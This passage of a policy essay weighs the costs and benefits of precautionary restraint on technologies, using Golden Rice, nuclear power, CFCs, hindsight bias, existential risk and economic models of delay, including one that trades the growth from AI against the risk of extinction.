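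Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the cost of the delay in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014). They treated the rice as available from the early 2000s and asked why India had not approved it. In their model, a government can't fully undo an approval, so it has a reason to wait for more information. The value of keeping the choice open is called the option value of delay. A sensible government approves the crop only when the benefits exceed the costs it perceives by enough to make up for losing this value.

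India still hadn't approved Golden Rice after a decade. Wesseler and Zilberman inferred from the delay that the government must have been acting as if the rice carried costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's influence. They also estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the same ten years.

The health benefit they assumed was modest. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues had estimated that India was losing 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency, and that Golden Rice could save between 0.2 and 1.4 million of them. A loss of 1.4 million years over a decade averages 0.14 million a year, which is below that range and leaves room for farmers to adopt the crop slowly. The weak point in the ten-year estimate is its starting date.

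### Was there a crop to approve?

Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies farming in poor countries, argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2016) that Golden Rice had been held up mainly because it was still not ready, rather than by activists. Breeders in the Philippines, where the work was most advanced, had not produced a version that yielded as well as the varieties farmers already grew, and nobody had yet applied for permission to sell it. Protesters did destroy a trial field in 2013, but it was one of several.

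The technical history mostly supports them. The rice of 2000 had at most 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids, the pigments that include beta-carotene, per gram. In 2005 scientists at the company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize and reached up to 37 micrograms. Breeders then spent years on one line before finding that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, and they had to switch to another line. India could not have given farmers a good Golden Rice in 2002 under any regulations, so much of Wesseler and Zilberman's decade was spent on development.

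Supporters of the rice reply that regulation also slowed its development. Potrykus complained in *Nature* in 2010 that the rules had delayed the project by about ten years. Regulators assessed each insertion of the gene as a separate product, which made it very expensive to develop several. The developers therefore had to choose one before they had seen enough of how it grew in farmers' fields, and they chose badly. The science writer Ed Regis blamed government rules more than Greenpeace in his 2019 history of the crop.

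Both sides could be right about part of the delay. Breeding a new trait into local rice takes many years under any rules, and nobody has shown how many of the years before 2017 lighter rules would have saved. The 1.4 million is therefore an estimate of what a finished crop would have been worth to India, and only an unknown fraction of it was lost because of restraint.

There were also other ways to provide vitamin A. Health workers in many countries give young children high-dose capsules twice a year, and manufacturers add the vitamin to oil, flour and sugar. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice. The added benefit of the rice would have gone mainly to children whom those programmes missed. Its supporters wanted it alongside the capsules because families get rice every day without needing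 a clinic.

### Approval and a court ruling

The developers applied to the Philippine authorities in 2017. By the middle of 2018, food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. Farmers harvested the first sizeable crops in 2022.

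In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, had brought the case. The court cited disagreement among scientists and halted commercial planting until the developers proved the rice safe and met all legal requirements. Under Philippine procedure for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle when a causal link is scientifically uncertain, and give the public's right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt.

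This is close to the strong precaution that critics describe. The delay is easier to date than India's, because farmers were already growing the crop. A child in the Philippines who would have eaten the rice in 2025 lost a source of vitamin A, though the size of the loss depends on how many farmers would have planted the rice and how well the beta-carotene survives storage.

Quiggin defends early caution about genetically modified food because it allowed time for research. This defence fits the first years of Golden Rice better than the later ones, since by 2024 people had studied the rice for more than two decades without finding the harms its opponents feared. The United States loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as similar evidence came in, whereas the Philippine ruling tightened restrictions on Golden Rice.

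### The harm left in place

Critics of precaution object to officials restraining a technology over harms that nobody has observed, and Golden Rice is closer to that case than nuclear power is. Nuclear power fits it poorly because scientists knew what radiation does to the body before the first power station opened, and the strictest measures came after accidents that everyone could see. Germany had run its reactors for decades before it closed them. If the estimates are right, it misjudged a known risk, and a rule against precaution under uncertainty would not have prevented that mistake.

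In both cases, people gave too little weight to the harm that would continue without the technology. Some leading American environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel, as *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* recounts. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported their country's phase-out of nuclear power.

Deschenes suggests a reason for this. A nuclear accident is visible and everyone knows which plant caused it, but nobody can point to the coal plant that caused a particular heart attack. When a child dies of measles because she lacked vitamin A, the underlying cause is also hard to see, since the death certificate will probably list measles as the cause. Officials also have reason to worry more about the new risk, because the public will blame them for approving a harmful crop but rarely for delaying a useful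 one.

Neither form of the precautionary principle requires this. The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, so a government that replaces reactors with coal has to count the harm from the smoke. A rule requiring proof of safety for every power station would have closed the coal plants first. Officials in Germany and judges in the Philippines asked for strong assurances about the new technology and much weaker ones about what people would use without it. Critics like Kazman say precaution works this way in practice, and he has good evidence in these two cases.

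## What the cases share, and which cases are missing

Governments mostly left fire, gunpowder and the engine unrestricted, while people restrained leaded petrol, recombinant DNA, nuclear power and Golden Rice for months to decades.

| Technology | Who could have restrained it | What people knew early on | How the harm spread | Could people undo it? | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Nobody beyond a single group, until there were towns | Burns, but not the effects of smoke | Burns at once and locally, smoke over decades in each home | Towns could rebuild | Impossible to calculate, but a lasting ban would have ruled out metals and engines |
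| Gunpowder | Rulers, within their own borders | Burns at first, war about two centuries later | Through war and trade, over centuries | Japan controlled guns at home, but nobody could undo the deaths | Japan had outdated guns by 1853, then caught up |
| Engine | Parliaments and city councils | Crashes and poisonous fumes, but not smog or harmful warming | Crashes at once and locally, warming worldwide over a century | Safer roads cut deaths, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries | About 8% of American output in 1954, for farm machines alone |
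| Leaded petrol | American cities and states, and the companies | Lead was a poison, but the effect of exhaust on the public was unknown | To most of the world, over decades | Sales could stop, but children did not regain lost IQ | Probably under 0.1% of American output, for a fifth of the 1923 market |
| Recombinant DNA | The biologists and the agency that paid them | A suspected danger, with no known case | The feared germs never appeared | Perhaps not, if a dangerous germ had escaped | At most about two years' delay to human insulin, plus unknown delays to research |
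| Nuclear power | Governments, regulators and voters | What radiation does, but not how likely accidents were | Across borders, within days of a bad accident | Only slowly, on contaminated land | In Germany, about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution |
| Golden Rice | Food regulators and courts | No known harm | The feared harm has not appeared | Perhaps not, if the genes had spread to other rice | Up to 1.4 million years of life in India over ten years, if the crop had been ready |

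People gave up little by restraining a technology when the restraint covered one part of it and they had a good substitute. How much they gave up had little to do with how dangerous the technology was. People dealt with quick, visible harms such as burns and crashes, though often slowly. They mostly missed the harms that built up over decades, which were also the hardest to undo. Early alarm was a poor predictor of what followed, as the contrast between lead and recombinant DNA shows.

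Seven cases are too few to show how common any of this is, and nobody drew them at random.

### Why fire is on the list and asbestos is not

Critics of precaution name fire and the engine because both succeeded. They could also have named asbestos, a fireproof mineral that builders used for decades while its fibres scarred people's lungs and caused cancer. Taverne discussed asbestos in his Prospect review but left it off his list of inventions that a strict rule would have stopped.

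Thalidomide is missing too. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs or other damage before the company withdrew it in 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, so very few American children were harmed. Her demand was close to the strong precaution that critics say would have prevented progress.

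Suppose a strict rule blocks 20 of every 100 new technologies, and 15 of the 20 would have done more harm than good. A critic could accurately list the other five, but readers couldn't judge the rule without knowing about the 15. A defender who listed only the 15 would mislead them just as badly, particularly if one of the five was as valuable as the engine.

### Knowing how it turned out

Even a complete list would be hard to judge fairly, because its readers know how each invention turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge changes people's estimates. In one experiment, students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence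 that gave one outcome as the true one. The sentence named a different outcome for each of these four groups, so three of the four versions were false.

Students who weren't told how the story ended gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those given no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the test using four different stories. In every comparison, students who were given an outcome rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

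The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable "by dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

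Fischhoff's groups were small, about 20 people each, and later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's estimates averaged 60.7 per cent in hindsight and 49.5 per cent in foresight, a gap close to Fischhoff's average. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, however, people rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, though they misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened.

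The bias is probably real, but its size depends on what people have to judge. None of these tests was about technology, so nobody can use them to calculate how much more foreseeable the benefits of Otto's engine look now than they were in 1876. They are still a good reason to distrust the feeling that any sensible official at the time would have foreseen those benefits. Hindsight can also make old harms look too foreseeable. Henderson's 1925 warning about lead now seems decisive, and Watson's confidence about recombinant DNA seems wise, partly because both men turned out to be right.

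### Thirty-four histories of early warnings

Hindsight is also a problem for the main evidence on the other side, the European Environment Agency's case histories, because their researchers looked for early warnings after they knew about the harm. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts 34 cases across the two volumes of case histories. Five describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a chemical in ship paint that damaged oysters. Many of the rest describe an early warning and a response that came late, often by decades. Gee says governments took more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to apply what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

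Chemists published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974. Gee reports that Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. An attentive company could therefore foresee at least part of the danger. This counts against Taverne, who accepted that the damage to the ozone layer had come as a complete surprise.

Governments sometimes acted fast. Gee reports that four to seven cases of harm were enough to bring prompt regulation of vinyl chloride (used to make plastic), the hormone drug DES and the pesticide DBCP. The harm was a very rare cancer for the first two and low sperm counts for DBCP. Rare and striking injuries are easier to notice than the slow damage that lead did.

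Someone also has to pay for the research that produces a warning. According to Gee, the European Union spent about €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3 per cent of it went to studying possible hazards.

The agency's histories are good evidence that governments have ignored warnings that proved correct, but they can't show how often warnings prove correct. A false warning leads to no disaster, so a collection of disasters will contain hardly any false warnings.

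### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the agency's first volume asked industry for cases where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged cases. Most came from a handful of works, including one by Wildavsky.

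They accepted a case as genuine only if it met two criteria:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it. A ban, a restriction or a warning label counted, but a decision to do more research did not.
2. Later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner list their verdict on every case, and the totals are:

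| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

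In 1977 American regulators required a warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. The same regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and pests in grain. In 1968 they withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981 the World Health Organization judged irradiated food safe up to a stated dose.

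The other two genuine cases did not restrain a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop, as in 1970. In 1976 President Gerald Ford ordered vaccine for the whole American population after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but no epidemic came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but others thought distributing it would then take too long.

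Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced" goes well beyond their evidence. They checked critics' claims, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so the figure of four out of 88 shows how often critics' examples stood up, not how often precaution goes wrong. The second criterion also puts the burden of proof on the critic, so the 32 unsettled cases don't count as false alarms. Among only the cases where the science was settled, four of 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up 36 of the 88. The unsettled cases include genetically modified organisms, despite the research that reassured Quiggin.

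The criteria also test only whether a harm existed, but a government can do far more harm than good by restraining a real danger. Hansen and Tickner decided that nuclear power was not a false positive, partly because it had problems with waste and cost as well as accidents. But under their criteria, closing a German reactor could never count as a false positive, however many people the replacement coal killed, because radiation is dangerous.

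Their list omits at least one false alarm of the kind critics worry about, the biologists' pause of 1974. The pause would have failed the first criterion anyway because no regulator imposed it.

### Inventions that nobody attempted

A deeper objection is that no review of this kind can count inventions that nobody attempted. An engineer who expects to spend ten years proving that a machine is safe may never begin, and then there is no regulatory action for a critic to list. We only know that the law discouraged Edward Butler from developing his petrol tricycle because he had already built one and wrote about giving it up.

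Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that for centuries people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas uses the example for a different purpose, but if a ban that never existed could discourage useful work, the real rules of the past century have probably discouraged some too.

Nobody can say how much, and the objection is no reason to think that the missing inventions were mostly good ones. Existing products can also keep inventions from appearing. Hansen and Tickner argue that cheap saccharin had been a major obstacle to the development of other sweeteners. If so, restraining saccharin made room for them. The review therefore doesn't prove that precaution does little harm, but a critic who wants to count a large loss from unmade inventions needs some way of estimating it.

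### Technologies that people gave up and forgot

Maas himself draws the opposite lesson from missing cases. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, he argues, while a project that someone cancelled at the planning stage ends up as a footnote. Restraint therefore looks rarer than it has been. He gives a long list of examples, including these:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon.
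- Designers worked on aircraft with nuclear engines, which governments dropped because of the risks and the cost.
- A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a plan for a national computer network and an early version of the internet.

Maas adds that his list is probably too short, since it covers only projects with public records. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so not realize that someone chose to abandon it. Fischhoff's students made a similar mistake when they came to see the outcome they had read about as the likely one.

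These cases are good evidence that governments sometimes give up promising technologies, but much weaker evidence for precaution. Maas accepts that the motive was often expense or a quarrel between officials, and that only a few cases reflect real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. An air force that cancels an aeroplane because it costs too much is not guarding against an unproven harm. OGAS might even belong on the critics' list, because a working computer network could have greatly benefited Soviet citizens, and Maas's account doesn't suggest that the committee was protecting anyone by stopping it.

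### The disaster that nobody could record

No list of cases can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list. "No invention has ever destroyed humanity" is therefore true in every world where someone is around to say it, including very dangerous worlds that were lucky.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate how often these happen by counting past ones, and the paper argues that this systematically underestimates how common any disaster that leaves no observers is. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates the effect with a simple model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

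Suppose a catastrophe strikes 50 out of 100 planets. Afterwards, all 50 of the planets it missed have people, but only five of the planets it struck do. Five of these 55 populations, or 9 per cent, would find a catastrophe in their records, although the true rate was 50 per cent. The records would understate the danger by a factor of 5.5, and if the catastrophe left no survivors, they would show no danger at all.

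*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies the same reasoning to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might destroy the Earth. It argues that observers will always find that their species has survived so far, so they need a way to estimate the risk that does not depend on their survival.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) denies that the historical record is biased in this way. The planets in the example all face the same known risk, but for people who don't know their risk, having survived is some evidence that it is low, because survival is more likely where the risk is low. According to a summary of his argument in a forum discussion started by Rose (2024), the two effects cancel out, and the record supports an estimate of the risk close to the observed rate.

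A contributor called Trammell worked through an example there. Suppose that the yearly risk of an eruption that kills everyone is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and that both seem equally likely at first. After people survive one year, the chance that they face the higher risk is:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36 per cent

It has fallen from 50 per cent. Someone who wanted to know whether it rains in a town on half of all days or a tenth of them would do the same sum after one dry day, even though rain doesn't remove the people who might record it. Another contributor, Lukas Finnveden, replied that a small bias returns, giving a figure of 38.5 per cent, if there are two inhabited planets and people follow a particular rule for reasoning about their own existence. Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live, and Finnveden found this persuasive.

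Thomas seems to be right that survival counts as evidence, but for technology the evidence is weak because the record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. If they had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, people would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of surviving this long. The hundreds of thousands of years that people have lived with fire add almost nothing to that record, since a hearth could never have killed everyone.

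## Whether the comparison holds when a failure could be global

Wildavsky's trial and error works only if people can still learn from a failure after it happens. The bicycle could never have harmed everyone at once, so its history may be a poor guide to a technology that could.

### Harm and ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, put this objection in mathematical terms. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm and reserve strong precaution for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They call such a loss "ruin", a word from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything can't place another bet, however good it is.

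Small chances of ruin add up if people keep taking them:

Chance of surviving *n* risks = (1 − chance of ruin each time)^*n*

Someone who takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly survive, but the chance of surviving falls to about 37 per cent if they take it 1,000 times and to about 1 in 22,000 if they take it 10,000 times. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

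This follows only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves each time, the total chance never exceeds 1 in 500, however long people continue. So the arithmetic is a good argument against taking such risks repeatedly, but a much weaker one against taking a single risk that people then learn to control.

Taleb and colleagues agree with critics of precaution about most of the past. They write that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes did limited harm, and that "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." Their rule would therefore have allowed bicycles, blood transfusions and trains. The car engine is a harder case because its carbon dioxide reaches the whole atmosphere. They don't think small amounts of pollution warrant strong precaution, so they would presumably have allowed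 Benz's car and begun to worry as cars multiplied.

Taleb and his coauthors apply the rule to two technologies that governments have restrained. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because even a bad accident does most of its damage in one region. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him to lecture in 2011.) But they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, including Golden Rice, because the new genes can spread to other plants and farmers grow the same few crops over huge areas.

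Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, objected that the paper ignores biology. In the lab's summary, the feared disaster requires modified genes to make one crop so attractive that the whole world plants it, after which a new disease destroys the crop and people starve. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues told another biologist that they had not attempted a statistical analysis based on biological experiments.

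That answer leaves a gap in the argument. We can use mathematics to describe what happens if harm spreads, but we need biological evidence to establish whether a particular gene does any harm when it spreads. For example, a gene for beta-carotene could reach every rice field in the world without starving anyone.

### Global harms that people survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), separated how far a harm reaches from whether its victims can recover. He gave these examples:

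| Who suffers | They can recover | They cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| One country or people | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

An existential catastrophe would destroy the intelligent life that arose on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Bostrom argued that people have to foresee this risk and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it. He thought there was probably no significant risk of this kind before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a comet or asteroid impact. People had therefore formed their habits and institutions around disasters that left most of humanity alive, such as car accidents, epidemics and even the world wars.

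If he is right, nearly every invention on the critics' list dates from a time when no technology could have ended humanity. The list can show that people coped well with the risks of that period, but it contains no evidence about how they would cope with an existential risk.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation unless governments have become far better at preventing its misuse. His main example is an imagined world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. A real bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make because of physics rather than any human decision. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*,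 Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe write that whether the urn contains a black ball is an open question, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it doesn't.

The comparison is vivid but leaves something out. A person drawing from an urn can't examine the ball beforehand, whereas inventors sometimes can.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, while American physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat released would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

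A fire like this spreads only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the losses were larger than the gains at any temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a temperature far beyond what any bomb then planned could produce. A bomb that could produce it would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then a further loss of energy to radiation would have stopped the reaction from spreading.

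Before the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, the physicists had convinced themselves that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the formal report came a year later and still recommended more work. Bethe (1946) told the public that the concern was "very well taken" and that scientists had to examine it in detail. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* points out that none of the more than two thousand nuclear explosions since the first test has ignited the atmosphere.

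This was precaution, and it did not stop the technology. A trial could not have settled the question safely, so the physicists used theory, which took little time. They wanted a good reason to believe that the test would not kill everyone, but did not require absolute certainty. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created, because people can only decide based on what they know at the time.

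It is less reassuring that the people who judged the test safe were also building the bomb, and that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from looking for mistakes. Experts can make serious mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That was a different calculation, and Teller's group had a margin much larger than 1.6 for the 1945 bomb. Still, an error of that size would be frightening in a calculation on which everyone's life depended.

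### A global harm with time to act

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are also a global danger, but people had time to respond. Thomas Midgley, who had found that lead stops engine knock, led the team that developed them as refrigerants around 1930. Earlier refrigerants could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, so a regulator who demanded proof of safety in 1930 would probably have welcomed them.

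CFCs are stable, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people, animals and crops from ultraviolet light. Chemists published a warning about this in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

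Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to end production almost completely, and every country eventually joined the treaty. The United Nations' scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

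In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which no treaty limited CFCs and their use grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The assumption of steady growth is questionable, since companies might have cut back without a treaty once the damage became obvious. But CFCs can stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so the damage would have continued long after companies stopped using them.

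Here people did learn from a global error. The harm grew slowly, chemists noticed the danger early, and the ozone layer can repair itself once the chlorine has gone. Manufacturers also found substitutes, though some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. But people had enough time to respond partly because of luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the ozone researcher Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have used bromine in these chemicals instead of chlorine, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought using bromine could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

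Whether people can rely on trial and error depends on timing as well as on how far the harm reaches. The time between the first clear warning and irreversible damage must be longer than the time people take to agree and act. The treaty on CFCs came thirteen years after the first published warning, but if a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, there would have been no time to act.

### How much risk must a delay remove?

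The size of the possible loss also changes how much a delay has to achieve. Take as a unit one year of the world's ordinary welfare. Suppose that each year without a new technology costs 5 per cent of a year's welfare, so a ten-year delay costs 0.5 years. Suppose too that a catastrophe would cost 40 years of welfare, roughly what a middle-aged person would lose if the world ended. The delay breaks even when:

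Cut in the chance of catastrophe = cost of delay ÷ loss in a catastrophe = 0.5 ÷ 40 = 1.25 percentage points

A ten-year delay for study and preparation is worthwhile if it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, but not if it would lower the chance only to 4 per cent.

| Assumption changed | Cost of delay, in years of welfare | Worst loss, in years of welfare | Cut in risk needed |
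|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 40 | 1.25 points |
| Each year of delay costs 20 per cent | 2 | 40 | 5 points |
| The delay lasts one year | 0.05 | 40 | 0.125 points |
| The loss includes later generations | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05 points |
| The worst loss is small | 0.5 | 0.1 | No cut is enough |

If the worst possible loss is 0.1 years of welfare, a delay that gives up 0.5 years isn't worth it, even if it turns certain disaster into perfect safety. Many local technologies are like this, so experience with them can make any delay look foolish. But the same delay can be worthwhile when the worst loss is 40 years.

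The initial risk matters too. If the technology carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a ten-year delay has to remove only an eighth of that risk to be justified. If the chance is 2 per cent, the delay must remove five-eighths of it, and if it is 1 per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough. A large possible loss therefore justifies a delay only if people have some reason to think that the risk is substantial and that they would use the extra time to reduce it.

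Discounting raises the threshold. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and a catastrophe twenty years away, the required cut is about 1.9 points instead of 1.25. A delay that permanently sets back the technology's benefits raises it much more. If the technology would eventually add half a year's welfare every year, and all its benefits came ten years late, the loss would approach 5 years of welfare and the required cut would approach 12.5 points.

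Nobody can look up these numbers for a new technology. The formula is still useful because people on both sides have to state their assumptions to use it. Someone who opposes any delay must believe that the risk is small, that delay wouldn't reduce it, or that waiting would cause large losses.

### What waiting can teach

The break-even example assumes that people decide once, but they can also wait and decide later with better information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley. A government that leaves the valley alone can still develop it next year, but it can't get the wilderness back after developing it. If the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has the option value that Wesseler and Zilberman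 counted in their study of Golden Rice.

Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 30 that nobody can reverse. Adopting it now is worth 2 on average:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2

Now suppose that a year's wait reduces the safe technology's value to 9 but reveals whether it is dangerous. People then adopt it only if it's safe:

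0.8 × 9 = 7.2

Waiting is worth 5.2 more than adopting at once, even though adopting at once looks worthwhile. If people learned nothing during the year, waiting would leave them with the same gamble for a smaller prize, worth only 1.2. If they could stop using a dangerous technology after losing only 1, adopting at once would be worth 7.8, slightly more than waiting. The case for a pause therefore depends on the harm being hard to reverse and on people having a realistic way to learn about it.

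Waiting can do irreversible harm as well. A patient who dies before regulators approve a drug gains nothing from what the regulators learned in the meantime. Anyone who counts the option value of delay must also count these losses.

### Three models of how fast to go

Economists have recently modeled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that could bring both great gains and disaster. Their conclusions differ partly because they make different assumptions about what people know and how they learn.

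Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that speeds up growth in many industries but may turn out to be harmful. People learn over time whether it is, and if the harm appears, industries that already use the technology may be unable to switch back. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more would be lost if it proved harmful. Private firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage.

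Their result assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by waiting, and that early users take risks without speeding up that learning. The model therefore leaves out faster discovery, the main benefit that Wildavsky and More claimed for using a technology. If only wide use can reveal a harm, slow adoption also delays its discovery.

Charles Jones assumes that people already know the odds. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), artificial intelligence raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year it runs. People choose how long to run it before stopping for good. They should stop when the extra growth no longer makes up for the risk to their lives, which happens when:

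Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones starts this ratio at 6, so people begin by using the technology. The ratio rises as they grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. How quickly it rises depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people use the technology for 40 years before stopping, by which time they are about 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard alternative formula, in which the value of extra consumption falls faster, they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

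An apparently technical assumption about welfare changes the answer from 40 years to less than five. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if the technology would help them live longer, because they are then weighing lives against lives. His model doesn't include learning, so it can't measure the value of waiting to find out whether the risk is 1 per cent or zero.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes two ways of learning about a technology. In learning by doing, people learn by using more of it, at the risk of locking in something dangerous. In learning by waiting, they hold its use steady and learn its effects through time and study, which also delays the benefits. The two can depend on each other. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product and enough years have passed.

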